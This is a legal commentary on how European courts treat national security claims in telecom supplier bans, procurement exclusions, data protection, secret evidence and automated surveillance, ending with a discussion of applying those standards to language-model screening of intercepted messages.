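More recent cases about suppliers concern keeping out a foreign company rather than favouring a domestic one. Elisa Eesti is one of Estonia's three nationwide mobile operators. Just Security's *Cybersecurity Meets Geopolitics at Top EU Court* describes its network as having Swedish and Finnish equipment in its core and Huawei equipment in the antennas and base stations that connect to phones.

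Estonian law requires telecom operators to get approval for the hardware and software in their networks. The authorities assess a manufacturer's risk under 12 criteria, including whether its home country has carried out cyberattacks on EU states and whether the company answers to a government without independent judicial control. In 2022 the operator Elisa applied to use its Huawei equipment. The authorities classed Huawei as high-risk and gave only temporary permits, which ran to the end of 2025 for 5G equipment and the end of 2029 for the older networks. Elisa sued, arguing that the authorities had not shown any actual risk or how likely it was, and the court in Tallinn referred six questions to the EU Court of Justice.

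Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta gave her opinion on 19 March 2026. She first had to decide whether EU law applied. This was fairly easy because the European Electronic Communications Code requires states to ensure the security of networks, so a national rule that does so falls within the code even if its purpose is national security. According to MediaLaws' *5G Infrastructure, National Security and EU Constitutionalism*, she relied on the "mere fact" formula, which the Court had repeated in 2024.

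The code lets states attach conditions to running a network, but they may restrict a company's freedom to run one only for reasons such as public security. Covington's *CJEU Advocate General indicates that communications network operators can lawfully be required* (2026) explains that judges would have scrutinised the approval requirement less closely if it had been a condition. Ćapeta classed it as a restriction, because otherwise states could limit access to the market much more easily.

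The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026) reports the Advocate General's view that states may in principle exclude equipment because its manufacturer threatens national security, and may assess non-EU manufacturers differently from EU ones. In her view, a general suspicion is not enough, and the authorities must examine what the equipment is for, whether the risks of the manufacturer's home state extend to the manufacturer, and whether the manufacturer's risks extend to the particular hardware and software. Estonia could still exclude Huawei's equipment under this test.

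It is unclear how much this requires in practice. Just Security notes that Estonia's main reason was that Huawei had made the equipment, not the technical features of each component. If a hostile government controls the manufacturer, the next software update could be dangerous whatever the component does today, so the three steps may amount to one. But the same supplier's equipment may be far more dangerous in the core, which manages the whole network, than in one base station. Ćapeta left the assessment to the Estonian court, though Covington reads her as broadly approving the level of detail the Estonian rules require.

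She also said that courts in Luxembourg cannot decide for themselves whether a manufacturer is dangerous, because they lack the necessary technical, political and security knowledge. A national court can, however, require the authorities to give reasonable explanations for finding a genuine risk. Those authorities may rely partly on EU risk assessments, including non-binding ones that had already identified Huawei as a higher-risk supplier. This helps a small state that cannot inspect every base station itself, but it could also let national authorities rely on a general conclusion about Huawei instead of the specific one that the opinion requires.

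The Court of Justice had not given judgment by early December 2026, though Jones Day, in *EU Court to Clarify EU Boundaries on National Security Measures*, had expected a ruling before the end of the year. In the meantime, the 5G permits had expired. Courthouse News' *Huawei ban faces EU law test as adviser weighs telecom security clash* reports that Elisa had already replaced most of its equipment with Nokia's by the time of the opinion. A favourable judgment could still help Elisa claim money, but would come too late to prevent most of the replacement.

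### Lithuania's excluded bidders

Six months after the Estonian opinion, Advocate General Andrea Biondi considered Lithuania's exclusion of companies from public contracts. Lithuania had passed a law after Russia's invasion of Ukraine that allowed such exclusions on national security grounds. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusions de l’avocat général à la Cour* (2026) describes two cases. Autovici lost its place in a tender for buying and renting cars because the authorities linked it to foreign entities they considered a threat. Skinest Baltija was shut out of a railway equipment contract because of similar information and two 2018 government decrees that had barred it from earlier contracts.

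Biondi's reasoning differed slightly from Ćapeta's. He treated national security as a separate ground for exclusion to which the EU procurement directives do not apply, which appears to favour Lithuania on scope. But he concluded that the ground remains subject to the general principles of EU law, including proportionality and the right to a remedy. If the Court agrees, a government may still be bound by EU law even when the detailed rules of a directive do not apply.

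The security body would have to assess each company individually and give reasons for its decision. It would need evidence recent enough to show a current threat, and that threat would have to be relevant to the contract. This could help Skinest Baltija, because decrees from 2018 are weak evidence by themselves of a danger in a later tender. A company with suspicious foreign links might also pose a serious risk when supplying railway equipment but only a minor one when supplying ordinary cars.

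Lithuania would keep considerable freedom. Its security body could bind the authority that runs the tender and decide how long an exclusion lasts. It could also withhold classified information from the company, provided the company learned the substance of the decision and a judge could see the whole file. The tender documents would not have to mention the ground for exclusion, because a careful bidder should know the general law. The judges began their deliberations after the opinion of 8 September 2026.

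### Who pays for a lawful ban

A state may have to compensate a company for a security restriction even if a court accepts the security grounds. Ćapeta thought Estonia had restricted Elisa's use of its property rather than deprived it of that property, because the operator could keep using the equipment until the permits expired. The Charter does not normally require a state to pay for such restrictions, but compensation might be due if the burden was disproportionate. The national court would have to check whether Elisa had had enough time to adapt, counting from when the government first proposed the rules, and what market risks a prudent operator should have foreseen.

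A Danish court was more generous three months later. TDC NET, Denmark's largest digital infrastructure operator, had used Huawei equipment in its fibre network since 2011 and had signed a new agreement in 2020. A telecom security law took effect in 2021, and in 2023 the Centre for Cybersecurity ordered the company to remove the equipment. On 24 June 2026 the Eastern High Court in Copenhagen ordered the state to pay TDC NET 80 million kroner, about 12 million US dollars (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*). The company had asked for 195 million kroner.

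The court treated the order as expropriation under the Danish Constitution. TDC NET had built the network in good faith and in practice had to replace all of it, and the authorities had directed the order at it alone. The company still had to remove the Huawei equipment, but the state paid part of the cost.

The Danish ruling's legal basis limits its use to other operators. The judges applied Denmark's constitution, so Elisa cannot rely on the ruling before the Estonian courts. It would have to show that its burden was disproportionately heavy under the Charter, or find a more favourable rule in Estonian law. The measures also differ, since Estonia's approval rules apply to every operator and allowed a transition of several years, whereas the Danish order targeted one network.

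## Parliamentary inquiries and secret evidence: when a security claim must be justified

A government may cite national security to exempt work that merely concerns a security service, such as a parliamentary inquiry into it, from data protection law. It may also do so to justify refusing to tell a person why it considers them dangerous. Under Biondi's proposal, the Lithuanian bidders would learn the substance of the decision against them but not see the classified file. The Court of Justice developed a similar rule for foreigners facing exclusion or expulsion on secret evidence.

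### Penalty points in Latvia

In a case about traffic offences, the Court of Justice set out how far the GDPR's national security exclusion reaches. A Latvian driver, B, had received penalty points, which the road safety authority entered in a national register. Anyone who gave a driver's national identification number could look up that driver's points, and the authority also supplied the information to companies for commercial re-use. B complained to the Latvian Constitutional Court, which asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR allowed this.

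In *Latvijas Republikas Saeima (Penalty points)* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union first held that the GDPR applied, even though keeping a register of drivers is plainly a job for the state. The GDPR's exclusion covers only data processing by state authorities in the course of an activity intended to safeguard national security, or one in the same category. Road safety did not meet the definition of national security that the Court had used for phone records. Latvia then lost because it had not shown that publishing drivers' penalty points was necessary to make roads safer, as the Court's *EU data protection law precludes Latvian legislation* (2021) explains.

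The words "by state authorities" do not appear in Article 2(2)(a) of the GDPR. The judges took the idea from the 1995 directive, reasoning that the GDPR's exclusion could not be broader than the one it partly replaced, which had covered only activities of the state. Eight months earlier, in *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court had accepted that the same 1995 wording also covered security processing by private companies, which is hard to reconcile with the later reasoning. For the GDPR, though, the Latvian ruling clearly indicates that a company processing personal data for national security purposes cannot rely on the exclusion for the state's own work.

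### The inquiry into Austria's intelligence office

In April 2018 the lower house of the Austrian parliament set up a committee to investigate possible political influence over the BVT, the domestic intelligence office that protected the constitution and fought terrorism. That September the committee questioned a police officer, WK, at a hearing open to journalists. WK asked to remain anonymous, but parliament published the minutes on its website with his full name. According to the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2023), parliament's reason was that the press had already revealed his identity. WK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, explaining that he worked undercover against street crime.

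The authority refused to examine the complaint because, as part of the executive, it considered that the separation of powers prevented it from supervising parliament. WK challenged the refusal and won. The authority appealed, and Austria's Supreme Administrative Court referred the dispute to the EU Court of Justice.

In *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v WK* (2024), the Grand Chamber held that the GDPR applies to parliamentary inquiries in principle. Whether an activity is excluded depends on its nature, not on which branch of the state carries it out. The Court had already applied the GDPR to the petitions committee of a German regional parliament, and it treated the Austrian inquiry committee the same way even though that committee's work was more central to parliament's role.

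The President of the lower house and the Czech government had a better argument about the subject of the inquiry. They said that because the BVT protected national security, a committee checking whether it did so properly was also engaged in a national security activity. This argument has some merit, since an intelligence office that takes orders from party politicians may miss real threats, and a parliamentary committee may be well placed to find that out.

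The judges distinguished the purpose of the inquiry from its subject. The committee was exercising political scrutiny because it suspected political influence, and this did not appear to be, as such, an activity intended to safeguard national security. Similarly, auditing a hospital's accounts is not medical treatment, even if it leads to better care. If overseeing a security service counted as a national security activity, an ombudsman or audit office examining one would also fall outside the GDPR, along with its records about witnesses and complainants.

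The facts made the claim look especially weak. The person who wanted secrecy was an undercover police officer, and parliament had published his name.

A committee that handles real secrets can still protect them through the derogation in Article 23 of the GDPR. According to the file before the Court, the Austrian committee had neither claimed that publishing WK's name was necessary for national security nor pointed to a law that allowed it. The Court left it to the Austrian court to check whether this was so.

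### What stays exempt, and what the authority gained

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *A parliamentary committee of inquiry* (2024) still exempts a committee's activity from the GDPR and the data protection authority's supervision if that activity is in fact itself intended to safeguard national security. The Court did not describe such a committee, and the BVT's own files on a suspected terrorist are a more obvious example of exempt data.

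The judges held that an authority whose main task is national security may still have to follow the GDPR when it processes data during other activities. They gave no examples of such activities, but paying its staff is probably one.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Austria's data protection authority could hear complaints about parliament, although the authority had argued that it could not. The GDPR itself gives supervisory authorities the power to hear complaints, so no national legislation is needed. Austria could have created a separate authority for parliament, since the GDPR lets states set up several to suit their constitutions. Because it had created only one, that authority had all the powers in the regulation, whatever the Austrian constitution said. The GDPR expressly exempts courts acting in their judicial capacity from this supervision, but it has no such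 exception for parliaments.

### What ZZ was not told

ZZ, a French and Algerian national, had lived lawfully in the United Kingdom since 1990 and had eight children with his British wife. In August 2005, while he was in Algeria, the Home Secretary cancelled his right of residence. When he travelled back a year later, the British authorities refused him entry on grounds of public security.

He appealed to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), a British court that can consider secret evidence. Two lawyers called special advocates represented his interests at the closed hearings. They could consult him freely until they received the secret material, but after that they needed SIAC's permission. SIAC dismissed the appeal in two judgments, one open and one closed. In the open judgment, it acknowledged that the government had disclosed "little of the case against" ZZ, and that what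 it had disclosed did not concern "the critical issues". SIAC was satisfied that he had taken part in terrorist activities in 1995 and 1996, but it explained why it rejected his denials only in the closed judgment.

The British government relied on Article 4(2) TEU and on the secrecy provision in Article 346 TFEU, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Case Watch*. In *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), the Grand Chamber held that EU law still applied. The directive on free movement requires states to tell an EU citizen the reasons for an exclusion "precisely and in full", unless this is contrary to the interests of state security. The judges treated the exception as a derogation and set out how national courts must handle it:

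1. The authority has to prove that full disclosure would actually compromise state security. The court may not presume it.
2. The court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, and must decide for itself whether security prevents disclosure.
3. If security does not prevent it, the authority may choose to disclose the missing material. If it refuses, the court judges the exclusion only on the grounds and evidence that the person has seen.
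4. If security does prevent full disclosure, the court may take the secret material into account, but it must make sure that the person learns the essence of the grounds.

The evidence gets more protection than the grounds, because disclosing it could endanger an informant's life or reveal how a security service investigates. A government might therefore tell a man that it suspects him of raising money for a particular armed group in 1995, without saying who reported him. The court must then consider whether the secrecy makes the evidence less convincing.

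Grounds and evidence can be hard to separate. If only three people knew about a meeting, telling the suspect that it counts against him may identify the informant. The judges required disclosure of the essence "in any event", but also in a manner that took account of the evidence's confidentiality, so it was still arguable that confidentiality could sometimes justify withholding even the essence. The English Court of Appeal settled the point when the case returned to it. It treated the essence of the grounds as a minimum that the need for confidentiality could not override, as WLR Daily's *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* (2014) reports. A government may therefore have to choose between exposing a source and risking defeat in a case against somebody it has good reason to fear.

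### Hungary's unreasoned opinions

Hungary offered people less protection than the United Kingdom had given ZZ. In asylum and immigration cases, a specialised body such as the Constitutional Protection Office decides whether a foreigner threatens national security. Its opinion binds the immigration authority, which does not see the classified reasons. Csatlós (2025), in *Striking a Balance*, notes that Hungarian authorities have long relied on such bodies, but describes the right to a remedy in these cases as "formally guaranteed but practically void". A person could apply for permission to see the classified information, but Hungarian law prohibited them from using it, according to ELENA Forum's *CJEU asylum seekers must be able to effectively express their views regarding*.

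*GM v Országos Idegenrendészeti Főigazgatóság* (2022) tested this system in asylum law. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022), a Hungarian court had sentenced GM to prison for drug trafficking in 2002, and another had granted him refugee status in 2012. The immigration authority withdrew that status in July 2019, after two agencies concluded, without giving reasons, that he was a danger to national security. The Court applied the essence-of-the-grounds rule and held that the authority could not systematically base its decisions on opinions that gave no reasons.

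Hungarian authorities continued to argue that the rule did not cover other immigration cases. Matevžič (2026) recounts in *Bukla (C-26/25)* that it was difficult to get that question to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. On the first attempt, the referring court withdrew its questions because the immigration office had withdrawn the contested decision. The office later adopted a similar decision, but by then the judge who had made the reference was no longer on the case.

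A court in Szeged succeeded with *NW and PQ*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in April 2024. The Court's *Citizenship of the European Union* (2024) describes the two applicants as a Turkish and a Nigerian national raising Hungarian children. PQ had come to Hungary in 2005 as a professional footballer and was the main carer of his two children most of the time.

The Hungarian government argued that EU law did not apply to these residence permits. The judges found that it could apply through EU citizenship. If a child who is an EU citizen depends on a parent so much that refusing the parent a permit would in practice force the child to leave the EU, the parent may have a right to stay under EU law. Authorities that know about such a family must check for this dependence before they refuse the permit.

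This is also why an unreasoned opinion cannot bind the authorities. They have to establish that the threat is real, immediate and sufficiently serious, and then weigh it against the family's circumstances and the child's interests. An official who knows only that an agency has called somebody a threat cannot do this. However, in paragraph 84 the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed a state to let a security body decide the matter, provided that the body gives reasons and examines all the relevant circumstances itself. Hungary could therefore keep the decision with its intelligence service if the service met those conditions.

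### Why a judge's access to the file is not enough

In *GM*, and again in *NW and PQ*, the Court held that the reviewing court's access to the classified file cannot replace the person's own knowledge of the grounds, because the right of defence includes commenting on the information. Hungary's system had treated that access as sufficient protection. This is a serious argument, since a judge is independent of the agency and can keep a secret.

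A judge who reads only the agency's account can see whether it is coherent, but may not know, for example, that the suspect was abroad that day. In ZZ's case, the government disclosed some allegations, including stays in Italy and Belgium and the possession of large sums of money. SIAC found his answers to these credible to a certain extent, but he had no chance to answer the allegations that decided the case.

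The Court allowed states to leave declassification to the authorities rather than judges, as long as the judge can draw consequences from a refusal to disclose. An agency that withholds its grounds without justification can keep them secret, but the court must then decide the case without them. In principle, this should hold whether the agency's finding came from an informant, an intercepted call or an AI system.

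The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result about the same Hungarian system in *L.P. v. Hungary* (2026). L.P., a Chinese national with a Hungarian wife and two children, had lived in Hungary since 1995. The authorities ordered his expulsion based on a classified report that neither he nor his lawyer could see. The Strasbourg court called the Budapest court's access to the file an "important safeguard", but the Budapest court had not given him even an outline of the facts or explained why it found the report convincing. The Strasbourg court found a violation of his right to private life and awarded him 5,200 euros for non-financial harm.

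The Strasbourg court asked whether other safeguards made up for the secrecy, so a fuller judgment from the Budapest court might have helped Hungary. EU law always requires that people be told the essence of the grounds against them. This protects them better, but only if their case falls within EU law. The Convention also protects foreigners who have no EU right to rely on.

### Single sentences and a substitute procedure

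Matevžič, a legal officer at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, which has litigated these cases, reports that after *GM*, Hungarian courts in similar cases ordered new procedures in which the applicant was supposed to learn the essence of the grounds. In several of them, the agencies issued new opinions saying the person was no longer a security risk, and so avoided disclosing their reasons. The original findings may have been weak, or the agencies may have cared more about protecting a source than about removing the person. Outsiders cannot tell which, but the duty to give reasons changed the outcome.

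Other agencies maintained their findings and disclosed very little, sometimes only a single sentence citing the Criminal Code provision for the suspected offence. The Helsinki Committee considers this inadequate, and it is hard to see how anyone could answer an accusation that gives no date, place or conduct. The Szeged court had asked what "essence" means. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not define it, but said that the person or their representative must be able to gain effective knowledge of the substance of the decisive material. The name of an offence will rarely give them that knowledge.

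Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, responded to *NW and PQ* with a new procedure. Under its Uniformity Decision 3/2025, the judge must invite a public prosecutor to inspect the classified information and say whether the person is a security risk. The prosecutor tells the person nothing, and according to Matevžič the judge does not have to explain why they accept or reject the prosecutor's view. ZZ had more protection in London, where the special advocates could talk to him before they saw the secret material and then argued his side. Even so, the Court of Justice required the British authorities to give him the essence of the grounds.

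PQ's case reached Luxembourg a second time because Hungary had also ordered him to leave and banned him from returning for ten years. The Court ruled on 16 July 2026 in *Bukla* (a fictitious name). The Court of Justice of the European Union's *EU citizenship* (2026) reports that the requirements for residence permits also apply to return decisions. An unreasoned opinion cannot bind the authority that orders the return, and the person must learn the essence of the grounds and be able to use it in the proceedings. Letting a prosecutor read the file in the person's interests, but not disclose it, does not adequately protect the person's rights. The Court again left classification to national law, as long as the judge can rule solely on the grounds and evidence the authorities have disclosed.

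The ruling leaves Hungarian judges with conflicting obligations. EU law requires them to set aside conflicting national rules, but Matevžič explains that Hungarian law forbids any court to depart from a uniformity decision, even one that conflicts with the Court of Justice's case law. Before departing from such a decision, judges of the Kúria must ask a special chamber to cancel its binding force. The *Bukla* judgment also returned PQ's case to the court in Szeged, six years after he applied for his permit.

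## What courts have ruled on automated analysis and self-learning systems

A person who learns the essence of the grounds against them can try to respond. This is much harder if the case began with a computer program that picked them out of millions of people for reasons nobody can explain. European courts have ruled on several programs that help authorities find suspects, and on one that decides who qualifies for a welfare benefit.

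Of the main rulings, only *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) concerned an intelligence programme and so directly tested a national security exemption. The others concerned policing or welfare. They indicate what judges require of automated analysis when the law applies, but do not settle whether the law covers intelligence services.

### The French intelligence algorithms

Under Article L. 851-3 of France's internal security code, the government can require telephone and internet companies to run programs on their networks to detect connections that may reveal a terrorist threat. The prime minister authorises the program after the oversight commission, the CNCTR, has given its opinion. The authorisation sets the detection parameters, which stay secret. They might, hypothetically, describe a phone that calls a number in a conflict zone, goes silent for a week and reappears near an airport. The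 companies compare their users' traffic and location data with the parameters, without examining the content of messages or telling the intelligence service who anyone is. If something matches, the prime minister can separately authorise the service to identify the person and collect their data.

The screening fell under the ePrivacy Directive because the companies took part in it. The Court of Justice treated it as general and indiscriminate processing, even though the program passes over most people's records in moments and no official learns their names. To find the few records that match, a company has to check everyone's, and checking a record is already a use of it. The court considered this processing separate from anything the service later collects about the people it identifies. It called the interference particularly serious, partly because the data could reveal what kind of information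 people had looked at online.

The Strasbourg court took a more relaxed view of collecting and immediately discarding messages in *Big Brother Watch* the following year.

Because the Court of Justice considered the screening so intrusive, it allowed it only during a serious threat to national security, the situation that can justify general retention, and only for a strictly limited period. A legal assessment for the German Bundestag (2021) concluded that the authorities must not permanently use automated analysis of communications data to detect offences such as child pornography.

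In paragraphs 179 to 182, the Court added four safeguards:

1. As with general retention, a court or independent body must be able to review the order.
2. The models and criteria must be specific and reliable enough to point to people whom the authorities could reasonably suspect of terrorism. They must not discriminate, and they cannot rest on sensitive data alone, such as a person's religion or political opinions.
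3. A human must re-examine each match individually before the authorities take any measure against the person, including collecting their data in real time.
4. The authorities must regularly review whether the criteria and databases are still reliable and up to date, using statistics and international research.

The second safeguard leaves some room for using sensitive data. A program may not flag people simply for visiting a religious website, but the words "alone" and "in isolation" suggest that it could count such a visit alongside suspicious conduct. Because the parameters are secret, only the reviewing body can tell how much weight the visit carries, and in 2020 the CNCTR could still only advise.

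The Court also required the authorities to publish general information about the analysis. If they identify a person for closer study, they must notify that person individually once doing so no longer endangers their work. Millions of people whose records did not match will receive no individual notice.

### Passenger records and false alarms

Most of these safeguards come from a policing case about airline bookings. In 2015 the European Parliament asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for an opinion on a draft agreement to send passenger records to Canada. In *Opinion 1/15*, given in July 2017, the court explained that the Canadian authorities would have analysed the records automatically before passengers landed and could have kept them for up to five years. It reasoned that how intrusive such analysis is depends mainly on the models, criteria and databases used. A human had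 to check each match before officials acted on it, because nobody had verified the booking data and general criteria will always flag some people wrongly.

The EU has a similar system under its 2016 directive on passenger name records (PNR). Airlines send booking data to a police unit in each Member State, which checks it against databases, such as those of wanted people, and against "pre-determined criteria" meant to find suspects the police do not yet know about. The Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains challenged Belgium's version of the system.

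In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union described the surveillance as "continuous, untargeted and systematic", but upheld the directive by interpreting it narrowly. For instance, a state may extend the system to all flights within the EU only if it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable, according to the press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). Belgium had also let its intelligence services use passenger data for monitoring. The Court held that a state could not add this purpose, because the directive allows the data to be used only to fight terrorist offences and serious crime.

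The judgment is unusual in giving an error rate. In 2018 and 2019, individual checks showed that the automated processing had been wrong about "at least five out of six individuals identified". The judges considered this substantial but did not think it made the system unsuitable, since officers could remove the wrong matches by hand. In *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022), the campaign network EDRi regretted that the court had upheld the directive.

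### How a small error rate produces mostly false alarms

When the people a program looks for are very rare, nearly everyone it flags can be a false match, even if it classifies nearly everyone it screens correctly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country screens the records of 50 million phone users, of whom 500 are plotting attacks. The program detects 90 percent of the plotters, which is 450 people, and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everybody else. That sounds accurate, but 0.1 percent of almost 50 million is about 50,000. The share of flagged people who are really plotters is:

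450 ÷ (450 + 50,000) = 0.9 percent

The program flags about 111 innocent people for every plotter. The table shows what happens as the program improves, with the same invented population and detection rate.

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Number of innocent people flagged | Plotters flagged | Plotters as a share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 | 450 | 0.9 percent |
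| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 450 | 8 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 500 | 450 | 47 percent |

Even when the program wrongly flags only one innocent person in 100,000, slightly more than half of its matches are wrong. *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, by the digital rights group epicenter.works, gives the example of a city with 100 terrorists among a million people, where a system with a 1 percent error rate finds 99 of the terrorists but also flags 9,999 law-abiding residents.

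This is why the Court's third safeguard matters and why it may be hard to meet. If an analyst spends half an hour on each match in the first row, one round of screening takes about 25,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 15 analysts. The analysts will also make mistakes. If they wrongly keep 2 percent of the innocent people on the list, 1,000 innocent people will remain alongside at most 450 plotters.

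A security service could reasonably argue for using the program to decide where to look first, because a false alarm may mean only that an analyst spends half an hour looking into an innocent person, whereas a missed plot can kill many people. That argument does not justify refusing someone entry or tapping their phone because the program flagged them.

The passenger system did better than the examples in the first two rows, with up to one match in six proving correct. This is probably because many of its matches come from databases of people the police already want, and because it looks for serious crime as well as terrorism. Searching only for unknown terrorists is much harder.

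### Why the Court ruled out self-learning for passenger data

In paragraph 194 of *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court of Justice held that criteria are not "pre-determined" if a system can change them by itself. The commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition* quotes the ruling as excluding machine learning "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process". The prohibition also covers changes to the weight of each criterion. For example, a program that gave more weight to last-minute cash bookings after analysing past arrests would break the rule unless a human had reviewed the change.

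The judges relied on the wording of the directive, and in paragraph 195 they added a further reason. Because AI technology is opaque, it may be impossible to find out why a program flagged a particular passenger. Without knowing why, an officer cannot properly check the match, and the passenger cannot show a court that it was discriminatory. Such a system could therefore deprive passengers of their right to an effective remedy under the Charter.

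The same concern led the Court to set detailed rules on challenging a match. Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to sue, though the authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves at that stage. If a passenger sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program applied them. The passenger must be able to do the same, unless that would threaten state security. The Court cited its judgment on ZZ, the man excluded from the United Kingdom on secret evidence, so it expects courts to handle secret algorithms much as they handle other secret evidence.

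How far the prohibition goes depends on which of the two reasons matters more. The argument based on the word "pre-determined" applies only to systems that change in use, and strictly only under the passenger directive. The argument from opacity could apply wherever the Charter does, to any system whose results nobody can explain. But the judges used it to support a prohibition on systems that change in use, so it is uncertain whether they meant to exclude every opaque program.

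### Police data analysis in Germany

In *Automated data analysis* (16 February 2023), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) chose to regulate self-learning systems rather than exclude them. The judgment concerned police laws in Hesse and Hamburg and applied the German constitution, not EU law.

In 2017 Hesse bought Palantir's program Gotham and renamed it hessenDATA. It linked previously separate police databases and could include phone traffic data and material from seized mobile phones. It did not use data from the domestic intelligence services. About 2,100 people had access, and the police used the platform in some 14,000 cases a year, 12,000 of them to prevent crimes before any specific danger had arisen. Hamburg had copied much of Hesse's law but had not yet used it.

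Hesse linked the databases because authorities had not shared information properly during a series of murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU, and the state's lawmakers argued that warning signs could go unnoticed if each system worked alone. The judges accepted that analysing linked data can be justified. But they held that combining data the police already have can be a new interference with people's rights, because it may reveal things that none of the original records showed.

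The more data the police may use, and the fewer limits the law puts on their methods, the stronger their grounds must be. The most intrusive analysis requires at least an identifiable danger to something as important as life or the security of the state. The laws in Hesse and Hamburg set almost no limits on data or methods and did not require such a danger for preventive work. The court struck down this part of Hamburg's law and let Hesse keep its version until the end of September 2023 under much stricter conditions.

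Unlike the EU Court of Justice, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court thought the speed of the process made it less intrusive, since a computer compares the records in seconds and nothing further happens to people who do not match. It was more worried about open-ended searches for statistical patterns, where the police have no particular person or event in mind.

The German judges considered self-learning systems especially intrusive because they can create new profiles of suspects and move away from what their programmers wrote. They also warned that a private supplier or foreign state could secretly manipulate the software or access the data. The police may use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards that make up for the difficulty of checking them. The judges did not say what these safeguards should be. They also did not examine whether the existing safeguards were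 good enough for AI, because the complainants had not argued the point in enough detail.

### Facial recognition in the Moscow metro

The Strasbourg court's ruling on facial recognition also concerned policing. Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of an activist holding a banner. The police found pictures of the protest on Telegram, identified him in less than two days and arrested him in the metro several days later. His offence was failing to notify the authorities of a one-man demonstration.

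In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights inferred that the police had used facial recognition to find Glukhin, although he could not prove it because Russian law did not require them to keep a record of its use. Nothing in the pictures of him gave his name, the police never explained how they had found him so fast, and the government did not deny using the technology when the court asked. This approach could help others who suspect that a program singled them out, because a court may accept their account of the facts if the state keeps no records and offers no explanation.

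The court required detailed rules on when the police may use facial recognition, and strong safeguards against abuse. Russian law allowed its use in connection with any court proceedings, however trivial the offence, and the government pointed to no authorisation procedure or independent supervision. The court considered live facial recognition, which searches for a face as people pass the cameras, the most intrusive form, requiring the highest level of justification. A peaceful protest did not come close to justifying its use, so the court found that Russia had violated Article 8.

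In paragraph 85, however, the court expressly declined to decide whether facial recognition is acceptable in general, and it acknowledged that fighting terrorism depends heavily on modern techniques. A government that used the cameras under a detailed law to find a bomber would have a much better case.

### Spain's welfare program and the security objection

Spain's Supreme Court went further on openness in a welfare case. BOSCO is a government program that decides whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. The electricity supplier enters the applicant's details, and the program returns a yes or a no, usually without explaining a refusal. In 2018, the transparency group Civio asked for the source code to check whether the program followed the law. The government refused, citing intellectual property and, later, public security. Two courts upheld the refusal.

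The government's experts argued that publishing the code would help attackers find weaknesses and reach sensitive data, such as whether an applicant had suffered gender-based violence. The National Cryptologic Centre added that publishing source code makes the weaknesses of any computer program more serious. The Tribunal Supremo counted that general statement against the government in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). If a risk common to every program were enough to refuse disclosure, nobody could ever obtain source code, and the law requires judges to weigh the particular risk against the public interest.

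The judges then weighed the risk of disclosure against its benefits. The state had not described the risk precisely, and the risk concerned one narrow application, while an error in the program could deny the discount to many people at once. Outside experts might also find weaknesses that the government could then fix, and Spain had already published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app. On 11 September 2025 the court ordered the government to give Civio the code.

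The judgment deals with public security, which Spanish law lists separately from national security as a ground for refusing information. Civio (2025) and *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) therefore overstate it when they describe it as, respectively, a defeat for the "national security" argument and the dismantling of national security as an excuse for secrecy. The court's method should also apply to national security, because the law requires the same weighing for every ground. But the result could easily differ for a program that selects terrorism suspects, since a suspect who knows the criteria can avoid meeting them, whereas someone who learns the rules for an electricity discount can mostly just find out whether they qualify.

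### Applying these standards to language models

All these rulings concern narrower technology than today's large language models. Suppose an agency gives a model a million intercepted messages and a one-sentence instruction to flag any that suggest someone is planning an attack. No list of criteria exists. What the model flags as suspicious depends on billions of numerical values, called weights, that its developer set by training it on enormous amounts of text.

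The agency could argue that the ban in *Ligue des droits humains* does not cover its model, because developers normally fix the weights before release and the model does not change its own criteria while the agency is using it. This argument fits the Court's wording, at least until the supplier installs a new version or the agency lets the system save notes and adjust its own searches. But it does not answer the Court's concern about opacity, because it may still be impossible to establish why a model with fixed weights flagged one message and ignored a similar one.

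Unlike most older machine-learning systems, language models can produce an explanation on request. An explanation such as "the sender mentions fertiliser and a railway station" gives an analyst something to check. But the model generates the explanation in the same way as any other text, so it may not reflect what led to the flag. A model influenced by the sender's name or dialect could still give a neutral reason. It is safer to treat the explanation as a lead and require the analyst to justify the decision from the messages themselves.

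The Court requires criteria to be "specific and reliable". The agency can measure reliability by running the model on messages whose meaning it already knows and counting the errors for different groups of people. This testing fits the Court's demand for regular review well, provided the agency repeats it after every update. However, terrorist plots are rare, so there may be too few real examples to show how many the model would miss. Specificity is harder to achieve because a one-sentence instruction is much vaguer than the parameters in a French authorisation, and the model's weights still determine how a longer instruction applies.

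Civio would also learn much less from a language model's source code than from BOSCO's, which contains the rules for the discount. The code that runs a model is fairly short and is almost no help in predicting how the model will treat a particular message. A court or supervisor would need the exact version of the model, its instructions, the records of past results and permission to run its own tests. The German approach of requiring special safeguards can accommodate these needs more easily than a rule about fixed criteria.

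An agency could avoid much of the difficulty by using the model only to draft criteria in plain language from past cases. Officials would edit and test the criteria and submit them for approval, and a conventional program would apply the approved list to everyone's records. This would probably meet the Court's requirement of pre-determined criteria, because humans would have reviewed every rule before its use. But the agency would give up much of what makes language models attractive to an intelligence service, which is their ability to find threats that nobody thought to describe in advance.

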